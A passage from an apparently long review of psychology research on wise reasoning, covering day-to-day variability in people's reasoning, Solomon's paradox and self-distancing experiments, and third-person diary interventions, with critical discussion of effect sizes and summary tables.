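At least two years after their first survey, 290 participants completed the scale again. The scale is about a conflict from the past few months, so they must have been describing a new one. Their two scores correlated at .48, more than twice the diary's average correlation between days at most eight days apart.

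Brienza and colleagues attribute the difference to their longer and more reliable scale. If that is the whole explanation, most of the variation in the diary is noise. Their correlation of .48 becomes about .53 when corrected for error, and the diary's .20 would correct to the same value only if a single day's score had a reliability of about .38. At that level, the Berliners' true scores would vary no more from day to day than they differed between people. Otherwise, something besides the length of the scale made the two-year scores agree.

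Several explanations are possible. Only about one in nine of the original participants took part again, and people who answer a follow-up survey after two years may be unusually steady. The sample probably also covered a wider range of ages than the diary sample, which tends to increase the differences between people. Response habits may matter most. While shortening the scale, the researchers dropped all the questions worded in the opposite direction, because answers to those clustered together whatever their content. Someone who likes to tick "very much" will therefore look wise in both surveys. Rudnev and colleagues found evidence of this in their English-language sample, where each part of the situated scale correlated at .23 to .32 with the tendency to endorse all six of their items regardless of content.

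The parts of the scale also differed in stability. Taking an outsider's view was the most stable (.66), followed by intellectual humility and considering others' perspectives (.56 each), while the search for compromise was at .47. The total score (.48) was less stable than most of its parts. This can happen when people keep particular habits, such as imagining what a neutral observer would say, but vary in how well they combine them.

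Consistency across different kinds of conflict was similar. In March 2014, just after the Crimean referendum, 240 participants described a conflict of their own and read a summary of the crisis in Ukraine. They wrote what they thought would happen there and what should be done, and rated their reasoning about it on the same 21 questions. Their scores for the personal and political conflicts correlated at .44. The researchers take this as a sign that wise reasoning may generalize across domains.

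However, trained raters also scored what 202 of the participants had written about Ukraine. Participants who rated their own reasoning one standard deviation higher scored only about a fifth of a standard deviation higher with the raters. Both self-ratings used the same questions in the same survey, so the .44 may reflect how people describe their thinking more than how they think.

### Set problems and trained raters

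In their 1997 study of three set problems, Staudinger, Lopez and Baltes used raters' scores instead of self-reports. Grossmann reports that the other two problems accounted for 7 to 25 percent of the variance in each score. Lasting differences between people could account for a good deal more than 25 percent, because the researchers also used 33 measures of individual differences to predict the scores. If a participant did well on all three problems because she was open and curious, a measure of openness would have accounted for that part of her consistency. The upper limit for lasting differences is the 44 to 74 percent that remains after subtracting the 26 to 56 percent specific to one problem, and even that is probably too high because 33 predictors will explain some variance by chance.

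The problem-specific part is probably not all error. In related studies that Grossmann reviews, younger and older adults both gave wiser answers when the person in the story was in their own age group, so the same problem can evidently suit some people better than others.

### What the estimates have in common

Raw correlations between single occasions range from about .16 to .48 in the questionnaire studies that report them. Even the highest leaves a lot of room for change. If Ruth reasons more wisely than Daniel on one occasion, she has a 56 percent chance of doing so again on another given the diary's correlation of .20, and a 66 percent chance given the situated scale's .48.

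The results support the claim that people's reasoning varies about as much from occasion to occasion as from person to person. The stronger claim, that most of the variation is within people, depends on the method. It holds in the diary, which used a short questionnaire, and in the American samples that had to supply contrasting cases. It is doubtful for the students and the situated scale, because the within-person share is 59 percent for the students and roughly 52 percent for the scale before any correction for error. However, people's habits of answering may make these two figures too low.

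Several of the estimates aren't independent, because Grossmann worked on the diary study, the situated scale and the Honduran study. Zachry and colleagues are from other universities, but they adapted their prompt from the situated scale.

Two of the studies measured intellectual humility, only one component of wise reasoning. That probably didn't exaggerate the variation, since humility was somewhat more stable over two years than the total score on the situated scale. But a study of humility alone could miss variation in other components, for example if a person's willingness to compromise changes with the opponent while her humility stays steady.

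In the table, "error included" means that the within-person share also contains measurement error. For studies that report a correlation, the share is 1 minus that correlation.

| Study | Sample | Occasions | Measure | Within-person share or consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin diary | 152 adults | 9 days | Self-report, three facets of wise reasoning | Correlation .20; about 80%, error included |
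| Zachry and colleagues | 111 US students | 833 reports over 21 days | Self-report, intellectual humility only | 59%, error included |
| Rudnev and colleagues, English | 357 US online participants | 3 recalled events | Self-report, intellectual humility only | 74%, corrected for error |
| Rudnev and colleagues, Spanish | 236 US online participants | 3 recalled events | Self-report, intellectual humility only | 81%, corrected for error |
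| Rudnev and colleagues, Honduras | 2,567 villagers | 3 recalled events | Self-report, intellectual humility only | 56%, corrected for error |
| Brienza and colleagues, over time | 290 US online participants | 2 conflicts, at least two years apart | Self-report, five aspects of wise reasoning | Correlation .48; about 52%, error included |
| Brienza and colleagues, across domains | 240 US online participants | 1 personal and 1 political conflict | Self-report, five aspects of wise reasoning | Correlation .44; about 56%, error included |
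| Staudinger, Lopez and Baltes, as Grossmann reports | Participants in Baltes's research program | 3 set problems | Raters' scores of spoken answers | 26–56% specific to one problem, error included; 7–25% shared with the other problems |

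## Situations in which people reason more or less wisely

People's reasoning varies a good deal from one occasion to the next, but we can only bring about good reasoning if the variation follows a pattern. Suppose a friend wants Ruth's best judgment about Daniel's loan. If her good and bad days follow no pattern anyone can find, he can only ask her several times and see what her answers have in common. But if she usually reasons well after a walk and badly right after a phone call with Daniel, he can choose when to ask.

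The psychologist Eranda Jayawickreme, who worked on a study of humility in American students, gives the example of someone who becomes more humble whenever she debates politics with a friend. Her general level of humility stays the same, but she is humbler during the debate. This pattern is called a situational contingency.

Knowing that people reason more wisely in some situations helps someone set up good conditions only if a feature of those situations causes the difference. Jayawickreme writes that seeing an interaction as disagreeable lowered the students' humility, but ratings from a single survey can't show which came first. Researchers can settle this by randomly assigning people to situations. In a 1973 experiment by Darley and Batson, which Grossmann recounts, seminary students who were in a hurry were less likely to help a stranger, while preparing a talk on the parable of the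 Good Samaritan made no difference. That experiment was about helping, but in research on wise reasoning, psychologists have most directly tested whether it matters if people are reasoning about their own problem or someone else's.

### One's own betrayal and a friend's

People may reason more wisely about other people's problems than about their own. Grossmann and Kross (2014), in *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, named this hypothesis after King Solomon, who gave others famously good advice but managed his own life badly.

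Their first experiment involved 104 University of Michigan students, all in romantic relationships. A computer randomly assigned 51 to imagine that their partner had admitted to having sex with one of their close friends. The other 53 imagined the same thing happening to their best friend. The students spent a few minutes thinking about how the relationship would develop and then answered one question for each feature of wise reasoning, such as how important it was to search for a compromise. For recognition of change, they listed the outcomes they could foresee. Raters then counted these outcomes without knowing which scenario each student had imagined.

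Students who thought about their friend scored about 1.1 standard deviations higher than those in the other group. If we picked one student at random from each group, the one thinking about a friend would have the higher score about four times out of five.

A higher score may not always mean better judgment. A student who rejects compromise with a partner who cheated on her may have thought the matter through carefully. It is also easier to recommend compromise when someone else has to live with it. But Grossmann reports that the gap was pronounced for every aspect of wise reasoning, including the number of outcomes people foresaw, so different attitudes to compromise can't fully explain it.

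### Looking at one's own problem from outside

If people reason poorly about their own problems because they are too close to them, they should do better when they look at those problems as an outsider would. Psychologists call this self-distancing. Grossmann and Kross tested it with 120 other students and the same story of infidelity. Half imagined being betrayed themselves, and half imagined a friend being betrayed. Within each half, some students asked "Why am I feeling this way?" and used "I" and "me" as much as possible. The rest used names and third-person pronouns, so a student called Anna would ask why Anna was feeling this way.

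Students who thought about their own betrayal in the first person again reasoned less wisely than those who thought about a friend. Students who distanced themselves from their own betrayal did better, and their scores did not differ significantly from those of students who thought about a friend. Distancing did not significantly change how wisely students reasoned about the friend.

In the third experiment, 469 American adults recruited online read a story about a betrayal of trust involving friends or family. Self-distancing again improved reasoning about one's own problem, but this time the people who used it still scored somewhat lower than those who thought about someone else's problem, a marginally significant difference (*p* = .071).

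The paper's subtitle states that self-distancing eliminates the gap, but "reduces" would be safer. With about 30 students in each group, the second experiment could reliably detect a remaining gap only if it was about 0.6 standard deviations or larger. In the larger third experiment, self-distancing closed a little over 60 percent of the gap, judging by the reported test statistics. Grossmann and Kross pooled the samples and estimated the remaining gap at 0.15 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.98 to 1.28. That interval includes gaps as large as the one in the first experiment, so it can't show that the gap is gone.

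In the third experiment, the researchers also dropped a question about how certain people were of what they had said, because answers to it were unrelated or slightly negatively related to the other answers. It was arguably the most direct question about intellectual humility. The remaining question on that feature asked how important it would be to have more information.

The third experiment included 267 people aged 20 to 40 and 202 aged 60 to 80. The two age groups reasoned about equally wisely, both about their own problem and about a friend's or relative's, and the gap between the two kinds of problem was similar in both groups. This was surprising because older Americans had reasoned more wisely than younger ones about conflicts between strangers in earlier research. Grossmann and Kross suggest, though they didn't test this, that older people know from experience how conflicts usually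 turn out, but that people of any age neglect such general knowledge once they have the details of a particular case.

### Real conflicts instead of imagined ones

Huynh, Oakes and colleagues (2017), in *The Wisdom in Virtue*, had people think about an actual close relationship that was going badly, rather than imagine a partner's affair. In their first study, 267 Canadian students described either a relationship of their own or a friend's, then rated how useful 19 ways of reasoning would be for resolving the conflict, such as considering whether others' opinions might be more correct. Students rated these as more useful for a friend's conflict (3.99 out of 5) than for their own (3.70).

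Of these experiments, only the second study, with 356 American online participants, had the same people judge both kinds of conflict. The averages were 3.85 for a friend's conflict and 3.79 for one's own, an only marginally significant difference (*p* = .099). The gap may be very small in real conflicts. The order of the questions may also have hidden some of it, because everyone rated their own conflict first and then answered the same 19 questions about the friend's, and people who remember their first answers tend to repeat them.

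Huynh and Oakes worked in Grossmann's department at the University of Waterloo, so a test by researchers elsewhere is valuable. In *The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Solomon's Paradox*, Xu, Zhang and Wang (2022) of Nanjing Normal University in China repeated the comparison with 399 online participants, using separate groups for the two conditions. Average scores were 3.73 for a friend's conflict and 3.50 for one's own, and the difference appeared in all five parts of the situated scale.

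The table gives the size of the gap in each experiment. The values in standard deviations are approximate conversions of the published statistics. For the second and third experiments by Grossmann and Kross, the gap is between thinking about one's own problem in the first person and thinking about someone else's problem from either perspective.

| Experiment | Participants | Problem | Gap in standard deviations | Share of variance explained |
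|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grossmann and Kross, 1 | 104 students | Imagined infidelity | 1.1 | 25% |
| Grossmann and Kross, 2 | 120 students | Imagined infidelity | 0.9 | 12% |
| Grossmann and Kross, 3 | 469 adults | Imagined betrayal of trust | 0.6 | 5% |
| Huynh and colleagues, 1 | 267 students | Real conflicts | 0.4 | 5% |
| Huynh and colleagues, 2 | 356 adults, each judging both | Real conflicts | 0.1 | 1% |
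| Xu and colleagues | 399 adults | Real conflicts | 0.4 | 3% |

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline. Longer questionnaires may make the gap harder to find, and the later studies measured how useful people think wise reasoning is, whereas Grossmann and Kross asked how people had reasoned. The first experiment may also have overestimated the effect, as small studies with striking results often do. The gap seems real, but for ordinary conflicts a third to a half of a standard deviation is a better guess than the original figure.

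Studying real conflicts instead of imagined ones also has a drawback. Xu and colleagues point out that people know far more about their own quarrels than about their friends'. Someone who is less sure about a friend's marriage than about her own may be right that she knows less about it. She may also rate compromise as useless in her own dispute because she has already tried it twice, while she has no idea what her friend has tried.

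### Problems typical of one's age

Wise reasoning may also depend on how well a problem fits the person's stage of life. Baltes and his colleagues studied this by having people think aloud about the life plans of invented characters. In Smith and Baltes's *Wisdom-related knowledge* (1990), trained raters scored the answers of 60 people aged 25 to 81 to planning problems from different phases of life. Only 5 percent of the answers counted as wise, and these were spread evenly over the age groups. In later studies from the same program, researchers changed only the character's age, and adults gave wiser answers about characters of their own age. According to Grossmann, adolescents showed no such advantage.

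*Age Differences in Wisdom-Related Knowledge* (Thomas and Kunzmann, 2014) compared how wisely people reason about different problems. Its 192 participants, who ranged across adulthood, thought aloud about a friend who phones to say he is going to kill himself, a problem not tied to any particular age, and about marital conflicts, which tend to matter more to younger adults. The marital conflicts were presented both in writing and in videos of couples discussing a long-running dispute. According to Grossmann's summary, younger adults reasoned more wisely about the marital conflicts than about the phone call, while older adults did equally well on both. Younger adults also reported more severe marital conflicts in their own lives and more willingness to engage in them, and these differences statistically accounted for the effect of age.

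A marital quarrel differs from a suicide call in many ways besides its relevance to young people, so the studies that changed only the character's age isolate the effect of relevance better. The raters gave credit for knowledge about life as well as for ways of thinking, and people know more about problems they have had themselves. The effect may therefore be smaller for the four features of wise reasoning. In *Value Relativism and Perspective Taking are Two Distinct Facets of Wisdom-Related Knowledge* (2018), Kunzmann, Nowak and colleagues gave 40 younger and 40 older people four tasks that supplied different amounts of context. The type of task made no difference to the scores, and the age groups did not differ in perspective-taking. With 80 people, the study could have missed a modest effect.

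These results are in some tension with Solomon's paradox. People seem to reason more wisely about the kinds of problems they know from their own lives, but less wisely when the problem is their own. The two findings are compatible if familiarity helps and personal involvement hurts. A 30-year-old who has been through marital quarrels might then reason most wisely about another 30-year-old's marriage. None of these studies varied both familiarity and involvement, so this remains a guess.

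### Status and varied emotions

The other person's status matters too. In Grossmann and Brienza's *Wisdom and Social Class* (2019), 730 American online participants described a recent conflict, filled in the situated scale, and then said whether the other person had more or less status than they did. Those with higher status than the other person reasoned less wisely. The link was weak, explaining between 1 and 2 percent of the variance, but it remained after the researchers controlled for income and education, which suggests that it doesn't only reflect the kind of people who tend to have high status. Participants with higher status also felt less close to the other person, which accounted for about 14 percent of the link. Participants judged their relative status after reporting how they had reasoned, so some may have rated the other person's status lower because the conflict had gone badly.

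Emotions are harder to treat as features of a situation. Xu and colleagues cite a 2019 longitudinal study by Grossmann, Oakes and Santos, who found that people reason more wisely when their emotions are more varied, but that the intensity of the emotions doesn't matter. If Ruth is angry with Daniel, worried about him and a little guilty about her own deposit, her emotions are more varied than if she is only angry, however angry she is. This agrees with the Berlin diary, in which people reported more complex feelings on their wiser days. But varied emotions may result from wise reasoning, as when Ruth feels guilty about the deposit because she has considered how the loan looks to Daniel.

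Results are mixed on whether wise reasoning is linked to positive or negative emotion. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people who endorsed wise reasoning more strongly reported more of both positive and negative emotion. This could reflect varied emotions, or some people may choose higher numbers on every scale. Huynh and colleagues found a link only with positive emotion.

### Why one's own problems might be harder

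Grossmann's main explanation for why people reason more wisely in some situations than in others is the viewpoint they take. People usually see their own difficulties through their own eyes, so they attend to concrete, immediate details, such as what someone said on the phone, and react emotionally. From a third-person viewpoint, they would think more abstractly and relate the event to its wider context, which makes it easier to consider how things might change or how they look to other people. In the self-distancing experiments, changing people's viewpoint changed how wisely they reasoned, but the experiments did not test whether abstract thinking links the two.

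One result of the second experiment also fits the explanation poorly. Participants who took their friend's perspective and used "I" throughout reasoned about as wisely as those who kept their distance. A first-person viewpoint therefore seems to do little harm to reasoning unless the problem is one's own. In the third experiment, distance did help people who thought about someone else's problem, but only in the younger group.

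Grossmann argues that the first-person viewpoint is especially harmful when an experience is threatening. A person who feels that someone is attacking her worth defends herself, her thinking narrows, and she moves toward more extreme positions at the expense of the people around her. Psychologists have tested these steps in research on threat, but Grossmann and Kross didn't vary how threatening the problem was, so the application to wise reasoning is an inference. The evidence from Xu and colleagues counts slightly against it. If people's own conflicts were threatening, thinking about them should have produced more negative emotion than thinking about a friend's, but the two groups reported about the same amount (2.47 and 2.51 on a five-point scale). However, people were recalling these conflicts, and the emotion may have faded.

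Grossmann also draws on comparisons between cultures. Events that feel threatening to Americans, such as negative feedback, don't necessarily bias reasoning in China or Japan, where people more often see themselves in terms of their relationships. Young Japanese adults also reason more wisely than young Americans about interpersonal conflicts. But the researchers asked about other people's conflicts, which shouldn't threaten the participants' sense of self, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of threat.

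Another explanation Grossmann considers is naive realism, the assumption that one sees an issue as it really is. People who assume this will not notice that the other side sees a different situation, and will blame the disagreement on bad will or bias. People do rate others as more prone to bias than themselves, partly because they trust their own introspection. This finding comes from outside wisdom research, and none of the experiments on Solomon's paradox measured it. Naive realism is also nearly the opposite of intellectual humility by definition, so it may describe unwise reasoning more than cause it. It is also unclear why naive realism would not affect reasoning about a friend's conflict, since people can be just as certain that their friend is right.

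Xu and colleagues also measured two other factors that might explain the gap in wise reasoning. People who thought about a friend's conflict felt slightly more positive emotion, mainly interest, excitement and enthusiasm. They also scored slightly higher on self-transcendence, here a sense of self that doesn't depend on other people and things. Together these accounted for roughly 30 percent of the gap. However, participants completed both measures after the reasoning questions, so how they had just reasoned could have affected their answers.

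### Effects on everyone and patterns of one person

An average gap between two groups could mean that everyone reasons a little better about friends' problems, or that some people reason much better about them and others no better, or even worse. Most of the experiments can't distinguish these possibilities, because each person thought about only one problem.

The second study by Huynh and colleagues gives some indication of how much people differ, since each participant judged both kinds of conflict. The average difference between the two ratings was only 0.06 points, but the published figures imply that participants' differences had a standard deviation of about 0.69. If the differences follow a bell curve, nearly half of the participants rated wise reasoning as more useful for their own conflict than for their friend's. Most of this spread is probably not random error, because people's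 answers to the 19 questions agreed closely, but not all of it reflects lasting personal patterns. With only one conflict of each kind per participant, we can't tell whether someone always reasons better about friends' problems or just happened to choose a friend with an easy one.

Huynh and colleagues tested whether the pursuit of virtue predicts who shows the gap. They measured it by asking people how much they wanted to contribute to others, do what they believed in and use the best in themselves. In the first study, students who scored high valued wise reasoning about equally for their own conflicts and a friend's, while students who scored low valued it more for a friend's. The second study showed the same pattern, but it was no longer statistically significant (*p* = .067) after the researchers corrected an error in the analysis. They also tried to strengthen virtuous motives by having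 people affirm their values. This had no effect on wise reasoning, so there is no evidence that such motives cause people to reason better about themselves.

The effect of a problem's relevance to one's age lies between these extremes, because it is similar among people of similar age but reverses between age groups. Someone who wanted wise reasoning about a problem would therefore need to know a little about the person, such as their age.

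### How much of the variation these features explain

Nobody can yet say what share of the within-person variance comes from known features of situations. Most of the percentages in the table come from comparisons between different people, so they don't measure variation within one person. The exception is the second study by Huynh and colleagues. In that study, whether the conflict was one's own or a friend's accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation between each person's two ratings.

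In the three-week study of American students, taking the students' ratings of the situation and the other person into account lowered the within-student variance in humility from 0.36 to 0.31, or by roughly 14 percent. This assumes that the labels in the study's second table were swapped by mistake. The true influence of these features may be smaller, since the students' humility could have affected their ratings. Other features that the researchers didn't ask about, such as tiredness or how much was at stake, could explain more of the variance.

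Solomon's paradox can't explain much of the variation in the Berlin diary, because nearly all the problems in it were the participants' own. Grossmann concludes that researchers don't yet know which processes produce most of the variation between situations.

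## Whether wiser states can be induced

Ruth reasons better on some days than on others, but that doesn't show that her reasoning can be improved deliberately. Her wiser days may be the ones on which Daniel's latest offense is easy to forgive, and a friend who wants her best judgment can't control what Daniel does. But the friend doesn't have to know why her reasoning varies from day to day to help her reason better. If she reliably reasoned better after writing about the loan as though it were someone else's, he could ask her to do that.

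The friend-or-self experiments tested one such request. Students who thought in the third person about being betrayed reasoned more wisely than those who used "I". But the betrayal was imaginary, and the students answered right after reading the instruction. Other experiments have tested whether instructions help with people's real troubles, and whether the benefit lasts.

### Consulting someone else, in person or in imagination

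Staudinger and Baltes (1996), in *Interactive Minds*, recruited 122 pairs of people aged 20 to 70 who already knew each other. They first measured how wisely each person reasoned about a difficult life problem, then randomly assigned participants to five conditions for further problems. Some answered alone, as in the usual procedure, and others had time to think alone before answering. Others first discussed the problem with their partner, or imagined discussing it with someone they had chosen and looked up to.

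The most effective real and imagined conversations raised scores by about one standard deviation. A randomly chosen person who had such a conversation would outscore a randomly chosen person who had not about three times out of four.

The result for imagined conversations is more interesting because an imaginary adviser can't supply new facts. Someone who imagines what an old headmistress would say about a loan is drawing only on their own mind. The gain therefore suggests that people can reason more wisely than they usually do when given a problem.

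The cause of the gain is less clear. People who hold an imaginary conversation with an adviser also spend more time on the problem, so comparing them with people who answered at once mixes the effect of the conversation with that of the extra time. The group that only had time to think helps to separate the two effects, but with about 49 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

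Time seems to matter in any case. In a later article with the same main title, *Interactive Minds*, Staudinger and Joos (2000) conclude that people did best when they talked to someone and then thought the conversation over alone, but that not every form of talking helps. In one setting, a real conversation, older adults also gained more than younger ones. Baltes and Staudinger think this is because people acquire knowledge with age that another person can draw out. So even a condition that helps people on average may help some much more than others.

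### Seeing a real worry from further away

In *Boosting Wisdom*, Kross and Grossmann (2012) tested self-distancing on problems that mattered to participants. During a recession, they recruited 57 University of Michigan seniors and recent graduates who had failed to find a job. An interviewer asked them to talk about how the economy would affect their careers. The interviewer told some to imagine events unfolding before their own eyes and the others to imagine them as a distant observer would.

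Raters who didn't know the hypothesis or which group each participant was in scored the transcripts for two features of wise reasoning. Participants who took the observer's view were more likely to acknowledge the limits of their knowledge and to say that things might change. Both differences were about 0.7 standard deviations.

In a second experiment, three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election, 54 students with strong political views, 47 of them liberals, imagined that the other side's candidate had won. They reasoned aloud about how two issues they cared about would develop over the next four years, either as an American living in the United States or as an Icelander living in Iceland. Taking the Icelandic viewpoint raised scores on the same two features by about 0.9 standard deviations.

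Part of this second gain may come from playing a role. An Icelander who admits that he can't predict American health policy is being accurate, and a student who plays him well will sound humble without having become less certain. The experiment on careers avoids this problem because everyone in it talked about their own future.

Both experiments are small, and in the one on careers the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.2 standard deviations. But their results agree with each other and with those of the friend-or-self experiments. In the Berlin diary, people felt better on days when they reasoned more wisely, and the good mood could have come first. In these two experiments, though, a better mood can't explain the wiser reasoning. Participants in every group felt worse after talking about the recession or the election, and those who distanced themselves reasoned more wisely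 even though they felt no better than the rest.

### Four weeks of writing in the third person

In all these experiments, people reasoned while following an instruction or just after an exercise. In *Training for Wisdom*, Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues (2021) asked whether practice could make self-distancing a habit that people apply to new conflicts without a reminder.

The four-week study had 149 participants from a city in southwestern Ontario, mostly students, with an average age of 22. Each day, participants used a computer program to report which of several kinds of social event they had experienced, such as an argument, an irritating encounter or a celebration. The program selected one event, giving priority to unpleasant ones, and participants reconstructed it and wrote down their stream of thoughts about it. The 77 people in the training group used their own names and third-person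 pronouns, so someone called Chris would write "Chris thinks" and "Chris feels". The 72 in the control group wrote "I think" and "I feel", as most people do when writing about their day. Participants had no training session on days without a suitable event, and they completed about nine sessions on average.

Participants came to the lab a week before the diary and a week after it. They recalled their most recent conflict or irritating encounter, thought about it for at least half a minute, and wrote a paragraph or more about what came to mind. Nobody told them which pronouns to use. Two raters who didn't know which group each participant was in scored the texts for five themes: intellectual humility, recognition of change, other people's perspectives, search for compromise, and search for a resolution. A theme scored 1 if it was absent, 2 if the person mentioned it once without detail, and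 up to 5 if they discussed it repeatedly and in detail.

Scores in the third-person group rose by 0.13 points (*p* < .001), while those in the control group hardly changed (0.02, *p* = .46). The gains differed significantly (*p* = .007). Humility, consideration of perspectives and the search for a resolution improved, but recognition of change and the search for compromise did not.

These changes are small. A gain of 0.13, added up over the five themes, means that about two in three participants mentioned one additional theme once. The separate estimates for each theme are lower and imply that only about one in three did.

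The two groups also did not differ significantly after the training (*p* = .32), although the third-person group gained more. Judging from the published statistics, that group started about 0.06 points below the control group, by chance, and finished about 0.05 points above it, so about half of the difference in gains was catching up. Some of that catching up would probably have happened without any training, because chance differences tend to shrink when researchers measure people again. Grossmann and colleagues report a correlation of .48 between the two sessions, so the initial gap should have closed by about half on its own, which would explain about a quarter of the apparent effect.

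More people also left the training group, where 57 of 77 members came to the final session, compared with 63 of 72 in the control group. The researchers used a statistical method that allows for missing data and checked for signs of bias. Still, writing about oneself as "Chris" for a month is an odd task, and those who kept doing it may be more willing than others to look at themselves from outside.

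### What changed in the trained group

The researchers had expected practice to make people distance themselves spontaneously, and there was some sign of this during the diary. On the one day a week when participants wrote without instructions, the third-person group used the third person for 16 percent of their references to themselves, compared with 6 percent in the control group. But the third-person group still mostly wrote "I" on those days, and in the final lab session nobody in either group wrote about themselves in the third person.

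Grossmann and colleagues therefore looked for a subtler change in how often people wrote "we" and "our" compared with "I" and "my". They treated a larger share of "we" as a broader focus on the self. This share rose in the third-person group (*p* = .04) and stayed the same in the control group. The rise statistically accounted for about 14 percent of the third-person group's gain in wise reasoning.

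That leaves 86 percent unexplained, and even the 14 percent is uncertain because the researchers counted pronouns in the same paragraphs that the raters scored. A participant who writes "we could each give up one weekend" has both used "we" and proposed a compromise, so the two measures partly overlap. People's focus may have broadened first and improved their reasoning, but the results would look much the same if wiser paragraphs just contained more of these pronouns.

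### A shorter study with a better comparison

Writing in the first person might make people dwell on their own feelings, so the third-person group could have looked better only because first-person writing was slightly harmful. The next study therefore included a group that kept a diary with no instruction about pronouns. Its 406 participants were American and Canadian online workers with an average age of 35. They completed about six of the seven daily entries, and they wrote about a recent conflict three days before the diary began and again one day after it ended.

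This time all three groups improved. Scores rose by 0.31 in the third-person group, 0.16 in the first-person group and 0.13 in the group without instructions. After the diary, the third-person group scored significantly higher than each of the others (*p* = .045 for both). The first-person group and the group without instructions did not differ, so writing in the first person evidently does no harm.

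People without training in self-distancing therefore improved about half as much as the trained group. As with the rise in scores during the Berlin diary, the writing itself may have helped, or participants may just have got used to the task. Separating these explanations would require a group that keeps no diary, which Grossmann and colleagues suggest adding in future work.

They report the third-person group's advantage after the diary as *r* = .08, which explains less than 1 percent of the variance. This makes the effect look a little smaller than it is, because it compares the advantage with the spread of all the separate theme ratings, which are noisy. Compared with the spread of people's average scores, the advantage is nearer 0.3 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from the third-person group and one from either of the other groups, the first would have written the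 wiser paragraph about 58 times out of 100.

The table puts the experiments on one scale. Staudinger and Baltes report their own figure, and the other values are approximate conversions of the published test statistics.

| Experiment | Participants | What participants did | When they reasoned | Advantage in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staudinger and Baltes | 244 adults in 5 groups | Real or imagined conversation | Right after the exercise | About 1 |
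| Kross and Grossmann, careers | 57 students and graduates | Took a distant observer's view | While following the instruction | 0.7 |
| Kross and Grossmann, election | 54 students | Took an Icelander's view | While following the instruction | 0.9 |
| Grossmann and colleagues, four weeks | 149 adults, 120 at the end | Third-person diary | One week after the diary | 0.2, not significant |
| Grossmann and colleagues, one week | 406 adults, 382 at the end | Third-person diary | One day after the diary | 0.3 |

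Instructions seem to work well while people follow them but leave only a small benefit afterwards. The drop from about 0.8 to about 0.25 may overstate the difference, since the early experiments were small. Kross and Grossmann also had people reason aloud about how a situation would develop, which gives more opportunity to mention uncertainty and change than the diary studies, which asked people to write down whatever came to mind. No experiment has compared the same people with and without a reminder after training, which would show directly how much of the benefit depends on the instruction.

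### New conflicts and later weeks

The diary studies go further than the earlier experiments in that the trained group did somewhat better even when participants wrote about a real conflict of their own, without any prompt to distance themselves. In the four-week study, the result held after controlling for the kind of conflict, whom it was with, where it took place, and how much people wrote. It also held in a separate analysis that controlled for age, gender, ethnicity and fluid intelligence.

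But the conflict may not always have been new. Participants recalled their most recent conflict, and in the one-week study they did this a day after the last diary entry, so some may well have described a quarrel that was already in their diary. If Ruth wrote "Ruth wonders how Daniel sees this" on Thursday evening, she will probably remember Daniel's side on Saturday. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show that she will approach her next quarrel differently. The week's delay in the longer study makes it less likely that participants described a quarrel from their diary, but doesn't rule it out.

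Both studies also covered only interpersonal conflicts. Grossmann and colleagues leave open whether the training would help with political disputes, conflicts between groups, or decisions that don't involve conflict, such as financial ones. Kross and Grossmann did find an effect on political questions, but only while the students were taking the perspective of an Icelander.

We know little about how long the benefit lasts. The latest measurement of wise reasoning came one week after the training. A survey a month after the four-week study found that trained participants felt more positively toward close others with whom they had since had conflicts, but it did not measure wise reasoning. We also can't tell from the two studies whether longer training works better. The four-week study had more sessions, but its final measurement came later and it took place in a lab instead of online, so its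 smaller benefit could come from any of these differences or from chance.

In a third experiment by the same researchers, talking about oneself in the third person did not bring the same benefits when people did it to impress others. An instruction to write in the third person therefore helps only if people use it to look at themselves from outside.

The researchers preregistered both diary studies, although they registered their predictions for the four-week study after data collection had begun but before they had scored the texts. They say that confidence in the findings must wait for independent replication. This matters because Grossmann also worked on the 2012 experiments and most of the friend-or-self experiments.

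### Longer programs

Some psychologists have built longer courses that combine self-distancing with other exercises. These courses usually target only intellectual humility. Lee, Wong and Krumrei-Mancuso (2025) searched two databases of psychological and general research for *The development of an online intellectual humility intervention* and found only two such programs among 17 articles on humility and interventions.

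One is a self-paced online course for schools and universities, with eight lessons of 30 to 60 minutes. Participants became more intellectually humble about political disagreements while taking it. This is encouraging, but a rise during a course is weak evidence by itself, since people in the one-week diary study improved even without instructions. The other program gave adults weekly online exercises for three months, and both their momentary and their general humility increased. General humility is harder to change than a single day's score, so this result would be important if a comparison group showed no such change and other researchers could repeat it.

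Lee and her colleagues designed Grounded to Grow, a program for people in conflicts over religion. It consists of four weekly online modules of up to an hour, with shorter exercises in between. Participants picture their conflict from their own side, from the other person's side and as an impartial observer, then write about it in the third person several times. Lee and her colleagues have published only the design and their plans for testing it, so the program's effects aren't known yet.

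Even a successful trial would provide little evidence about which part of the program worked. Besides the third-person writing, participants watch a short film of lightning and mountains meant to inspire awe, practice self-compassion, do a stretching exercise linked to a chosen value, and write affirmations of what they care about. There is reason to doubt that the affirmations help, because in experiments by Huynh and colleagues, affirming people's values had no effect on how useful they thought wise reasoning was. However, that exercise was brief, and Lee and colleagues use affirmation partly for another purpose. They think people who feel secure in their values will be less defensive when examining the limits of their beliefs, which seems plausible in a religious quarrel.

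### Better reasoning or better paragraphs

Raters can only score what people say or write, so an instruction could raise scores by teaching people to say what raters look for, without changing how they think about the conflict or what they do about it.

In a letter in the handbook chapter by Oakes and colleagues, a woman complains to an advice columnist that her husband plays political news clips to their guests, who are too polite to object, and asks how to make him stop. She could write that she doesn't fully know his motives, that he may not always behave this way, that their friends see the matter differently, and that some arrangement might suit everyone. Raters would give her credit for each of these statements, even if she were still as sure as before that he is a boor.

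The scoring in the diary studies does little to rule this out. Raters rarely used levels 3 and 5, so nearly every score meant that a theme was absent, mentioned in passing, or discussed in some depth. Much of the measured gain may be passing mentions. Third-person writing also resembles storytelling, and someone who has written "Ruth is angry because Daniel went on holiday" will easily go on to describe what Daniel was thinking. After nine such entries, the writer may include the other person's thoughts out of habit.

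Other details count against the idea that people only learned to sound wise. The diary instructions were about pronouns and never mentioned humility, compromise or other people's views, so participants could not have copied those themes from them. In the four-week study, nobody in the trained group wrote about themselves in the third person at the end, so a leftover style did not affect the ratings. The trained group's gain also remained after the researchers controlled for length, so it did not come just from writing more. In the one-week study, however, some of the third-person style carried over into the final survey and may have influenced the raters.

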